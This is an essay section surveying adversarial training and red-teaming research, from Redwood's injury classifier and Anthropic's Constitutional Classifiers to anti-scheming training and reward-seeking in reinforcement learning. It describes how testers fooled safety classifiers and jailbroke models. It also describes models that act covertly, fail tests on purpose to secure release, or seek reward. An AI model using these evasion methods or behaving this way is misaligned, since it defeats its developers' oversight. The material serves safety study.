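Shlegeris (2021) explained in *Redwood Research's current project* that the first goal was a filter so good that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of producing an injury. People comparing the filtered and unfiltered stories should also prefer the filtered version about half the time. Without this second condition, a filter could succeed by rejecting everything.

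As of 20 September, the best classifier still accepted a continuation in which the narrator drops a baby while running. At that stage Redwood counted a failure only if the story generator had recognised the injury, because the researchers wanted to concentrate on failures the system should have been able to avoid. They checked this by having the generator continue the story and seeing whether the character was described as hurt.

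*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which a generator with 2.7 billion parameters read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was too high, the generator wrote another.

The classifier first trained on 166,210 examples that contractors had labelled. Redwood then attacked it in three rounds and trained it on the results:

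1. Contractors wrote stories by hand. They could see the classifier's estimate and submitted a story if they thought it contained an injury and the estimate was below 5%. This round added 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten examples. Redwood kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted and had people label them, which added another 12,514. Checking a story takes much less time than inventing one.
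3. Contractors rewrote stories with a special tool, which added 4,904.

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's estimate. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the estimate most. The contractor chose among them and made sure someone in the story still got hurt. Christiano expected future red teams to resemble this combination of human judgment and automated search more closely than they resemble simple automated attacks.

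### What the training changed

The table shows the average time contractors needed to find a failure.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, with or without the tool. But the tool offset most of that gain, since a contractor using it needed only six minutes more to break the final classifier than an unaided contractor needed to break the original.

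Redwood tested the classifiers on 100,033 new ordinary stories, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the injuries, and a version trained only on the handwritten attacks missed three, so adversarial training made no detectable difference on this measure.

These low numbers came mainly from a very strict threshold. The filter rejected any continuation to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury. This blocked about a quarter of harmless stories and over half of the continuations the generator proposed, yet people still preferred the filtered versions about 49% of the time. The original classifier was therefore quite reliable without adversarial training. Redwood could set such a strict threshold because a story can usually continue in many harmless ways, which may not be true of more demanding tasks.

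A test with so few failures also can't reliably show which of two classifiers is better. Suppose one classifier misses an average of three injuries per test of this size and a better one misses 1.5. The better classifier will still miss at least as many injuries as the other in about a third of such tests. Larger tests are expensive. Redwood estimated that labelling 30,000 ordinary examples cost about $10,000. At that price, demonstrating ten nines of reliability (at most one failure in 10 billion) would cost $10 billion, because the rule of three described earlier requires 30 billion examples without a failure.

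The final classifier recognised most of the adversarial rewrites that contractors had aimed at earlier versions. Rewrites aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so its remaining faults seem to be ones that training had missed rather than created. This is encouraging, but all these rewrites came from the same kind of attack, so they are limited evidence of how far the benefit of training carried over.

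The remaining failures also seemed less serious. One researcher rated ten examples that had fooled each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst from the original classifier mentioned a character's lost hand, while the worst from the final one only implied that a character's father was dead. But the samples were small, and Redwood soon found much worse examples.

### Redwood's later assessment

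Redwood later wrote that the project had fallen well short of its target and that its first announcement had been too positive. Ziegler told AXRP that the results were "a little bit disappointing". After publication, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass the filter.

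Redwood thought its instructions to the contractors were partly responsible. It had asked them to make the classifier's estimate as low as possible while keeping an injury in the story, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody's throat had been cut the day before. The classifier then had few blatant injuries to learn from. Under Christiano's rule of weighting a mistake by its importance, missing the exploding eyes would have counted for more than missing the hint.

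The classifier had also barely learned from the adversarial examples. With the threshold raised to 50%, it classified over 99% of a separate set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although people had labelled most rewrites of this kind as injurious. Its small size may explain this. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) supports that explanation, since it found that larger models became clearly more robust with adversarial training but hardly at all when trained only on clean data. Ziegler and colleagues also expected larger models to do better, but they thought the basic problem would remain because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

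Another weakness was that Redwood updated the classifier only once during the final attack, and contractors kept reusing the few tricks that worked. Redwood suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of an attack, such as the tool's often odd wording, and becoming more cautious only when they were present. *Sleeper Agents* later found a similar effect in language models with planted triggers.

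Redwood proposed retraining the classifier after every small batch of attacks. A classifier that had learned to recognise artificial stories would reject them, so contractors would have to write stories that looked real. Christiano's distinguisher was meant to push the synthesizer towards realistic inputs in the same way. Redwood did not test retraining this often in the project, so the experiment does not show how much it would have helped.

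The researchers also wanted a task in which only a competent model could cause a catastrophe. Their classifier could fail because it did not understand a story, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes without being any better aligned. They suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the story generator itself. A weak generator would then rarely fail, and a generator that could describe an injury vividly should also be able to learn not to. This would have brought the project closer to the malign failures that Christiano cared about.

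### Whether the adversary needs to know more

Shlegeris pointed out a difficulty with automating the search for a classifier's mistakes. A method that can find them before deployment can also help catch them afterwards. If a second model detects injuries that the first one misses, developers can simply run both on every story. Generated cases are still useful because running two models takes more compute than running one, and training on these cases can transfer the second model's ability to the first.

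Redwood made a stronger version of this argument for the case where the adversary is built from the same base model as the classifier. If the adversary can detect an injury in a story, the classifier should be able to learn to detect it too, so training on the adversary's examples may not improve the classifier. Redwood later said that the question was more subtle than it had thought.

One reason for doubt is that an adversary can try thousands of wordings and keep one that works, while a classifier processes each story only once. The model behind Redwood's tool did not need more knowledge of injuries than the classifier had, because it could test many replacements for each word. An adversary can therefore fool a classifier by using more computation, without extra knowledge. This supports Christiano's hope that a synthesizer would not have to be much smarter than the actor.

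### Training on the cases used for testing

Once developers find a failure, they can train on it or keep it as a test. In his post about Redwood, Christiano wrote that they might not want to train on the failures, because the model may overfit, learning to handle those examples without correcting the underlying problem. They would still want to see the failures to know that there is a problem.

Suppose a model has 20 faults and a red team finds ten of them. If developers train the model on all ten and repeat the tests, it passes every one, but half of its faults remain. If they instead train on five and keep the other five for testing, they can learn whether the training also fixes faults it didn't cover. If three of the five test faults have disappeared, some of the undiscovered faults probably have too. If all five remain, the training has fixed only the faults it covered.

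This test works only once, because after the developers train on the remaining five faults, they need new ones for the next test. The faults they kept back may also be a poor guide to the ten that nobody found, because the red team found them with its usual methods, and those methods may tend to miss faults like the other ten.

Christiano suggested testing the red team as well, by giving it artificial cases that contain a critical problem and checking whether it notices. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) used such cases to train an auditor, a language model that investigates other models. They planted a hidden behaviour in each target model's instructions and had the auditor look for it.

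Rosu and Wang's first two rewards failed. One rewarded the auditor for transcripts that looked concerning, and the other for identifying the planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and made half of the training targets harmless so that the auditor would also learn to recognise when there was nothing to find.

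After this training, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It hardly ever raised false alarms. The skill also carried over to targets that had acquired their hidden behaviour through training, and to a different set of investigative tools. This is good evidence that an adversary can learn something general from artificial cases. But researchers had chosen those hidden behaviours too, and an unplanned fault might be harder to find.

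Rosu and Wang report that leading developers increasingly rely on automated auditors before releasing models. This is a step towards the departments Christiano imagined, but they also cite evidence that current auditing systems largely fail against models trained to resist them.

### Filters built from written rules

Redwood paid people to find and label most of its hard cases. Anthropic has since had language models write the training data for a similar kind of filter. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with written rules about permitted and forbidden content. For example, a model may explain common household chemicals but must not explain how to make a chemical weapon. Language models used these rules to write many example requests and answers, then translated the examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get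 around a model's safety training. The researchers used this data to train one classifier to check what users ask and another to check what the model answers.

The filters reduced the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the model's refusal rate on ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running it by about 24%.

Human testers were a harder test because they could invent their own attacks. They spent over 3,000 hours attacking an earlier, stricter prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then challenged the public to get the improved version to answer eight forbidden questions. Four of the 339 participants got it to answer all eight within about a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

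The filters therefore worked against many attacks that were not in their training data, but not all of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that also examines the model's internal activations and refuses only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours of testing.

These results are much better than Redwood's, though the tasks differ. A universal jailbreak has to work on many questions, so a filter can prevent universal jailbreaks even if it lets some bad answers through. Anthropic could also write down what it wanted to forbid. The method offers less protection against a catastrophe that nobody has thought to include in the rules.

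### Training on alignment scenarios

OpenAI and Apollo Research have tried to change a model's own behaviour in this way, instead of filtering its outputs. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) wanted to prevent covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts important information. For instance, a model might fail a test on purpose because it expects that a high score would stop it from being released. They wrote principles against such behaviour and trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about the principles before acting.

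After training, the rate of covert actions in 26 tests that differed from the training scenarios fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. This appears to be strong evidence that the training carried over, but some of the improvement may disappear when a model thinks its situation is real. The trained models mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief itself makes covert actions less likely.

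Even the measured rate of 0.4% is far above what Christiano's standard for catastrophes allows. At that rate, a model would act covertly in about 4,000 out of a million similar situations. The training can still be worthwhile for failures that people can detect and correct.

A 2026 study by Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI is the closest recent test of whether generated scenarios can improve a model's character more broadly. They used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility. The models improved on several alignment tests as well as on the targeted traits. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) summarise the study and attempt to replicate it in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They had to make their own scenarios and training data because OpenAI did not publish the details of its own.

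The training was small by current standards, at 51,200 attempts (100 steps of 32 prompts, with 16 attempts at each prompt). Afterward, the open model GPT-OSS-20B showed more of the desired traits in subject areas the training had left out. It also did better on general alignment tests and was harder to corrupt with prompts that told it to play a harmful character.

Two newer open models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that these models had less room to improve, or that the synthetic data were not good enough for them. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. The first would be harmless, but the second would mean that developers have to keep improving the generator as their models improve, much as Christiano wanted the red team to stay ahead of the model.

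These studies train on scenarios designed to exercise a desired trait. Unlike adversarial data synthesis as Christiano described it, they do not necessarily search for the cases on which the current model does worst. They show that good behaviour can spread beyond the generated cases, but provide less evidence on whether such training corrects the rare failures that an adversary would look for.

### When varied cases favour the wrong lesson

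Developers might try to cover more of those failures by making the generated cases as varied as possible. This makes it harder for a model to memorise answers, but it may also favour a model that works out what its grader will reward in each new case. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

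A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps to explain why. The report considers a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of all attempts and scores better than the alternatives by an average of Ā, then each batch of training increases the logarithm of the behaviour's weight by

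κη × π × Ā,

where κη is a constant that depends on the training method. A behaviour therefore spreads faster if it is already common or if it earns more than the alternatives.

Suppose a model has two equally successful ways to do each task. It can use a habit that works only on that task, which it does in 10% of its attempts there, or it can work out what the grader wants, which it does in 0.1% of its attempts at every task. If developers divide a fixed number of attempts equally among the tasks, the shares at the start of training are as follows.

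| Number of tasks | Attempts using any one habit | Attempts aimed at the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

With one task, the habit gains weight 100 times as fast as grader-seeking. With 100 tasks, the two gain weight at the same rate, and with 1,000 tasks grader-seeking gains it ten times as fast. If grader-seeking started out ten times rarer, ten times as many tasks would offset that. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very unlikely at first.

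The calculation leaves out a model that sincerely tries to do what its developers want, which is also a strategy that works on every task. Variety should help this model against narrow habits as much as it helps the grader-seeking one. The grader-seeking model has an advantage over this one only when the grader is wrong. Adversarial synthesis may make such cases more common, because it searches for unusual situations, where overseers are also more likely to make mistakes.

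Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during one training run of o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that an attempt to repeat their experiment with the open model Olmo 3 found no such effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though a single replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result.

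A model can also learn the wrong lesson from the way examples combine. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in small models that adding clean, contrasting data can activate harmful examples that did little on their own.

Developers may be able to predict some of these effects before training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps predict its behaviour afterwards, but some alignment-relevant behaviours become much more or less common during training. Predictions improved when they accounted for both how common a behaviour was at the start and how much reward it would earn. A developer could make the same estimate for a new set of generated cases and leave out those that seem likely to reward deception. This requires a way to recognise deceptive attempts,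 and a grader that can already recognise them would not reward them.
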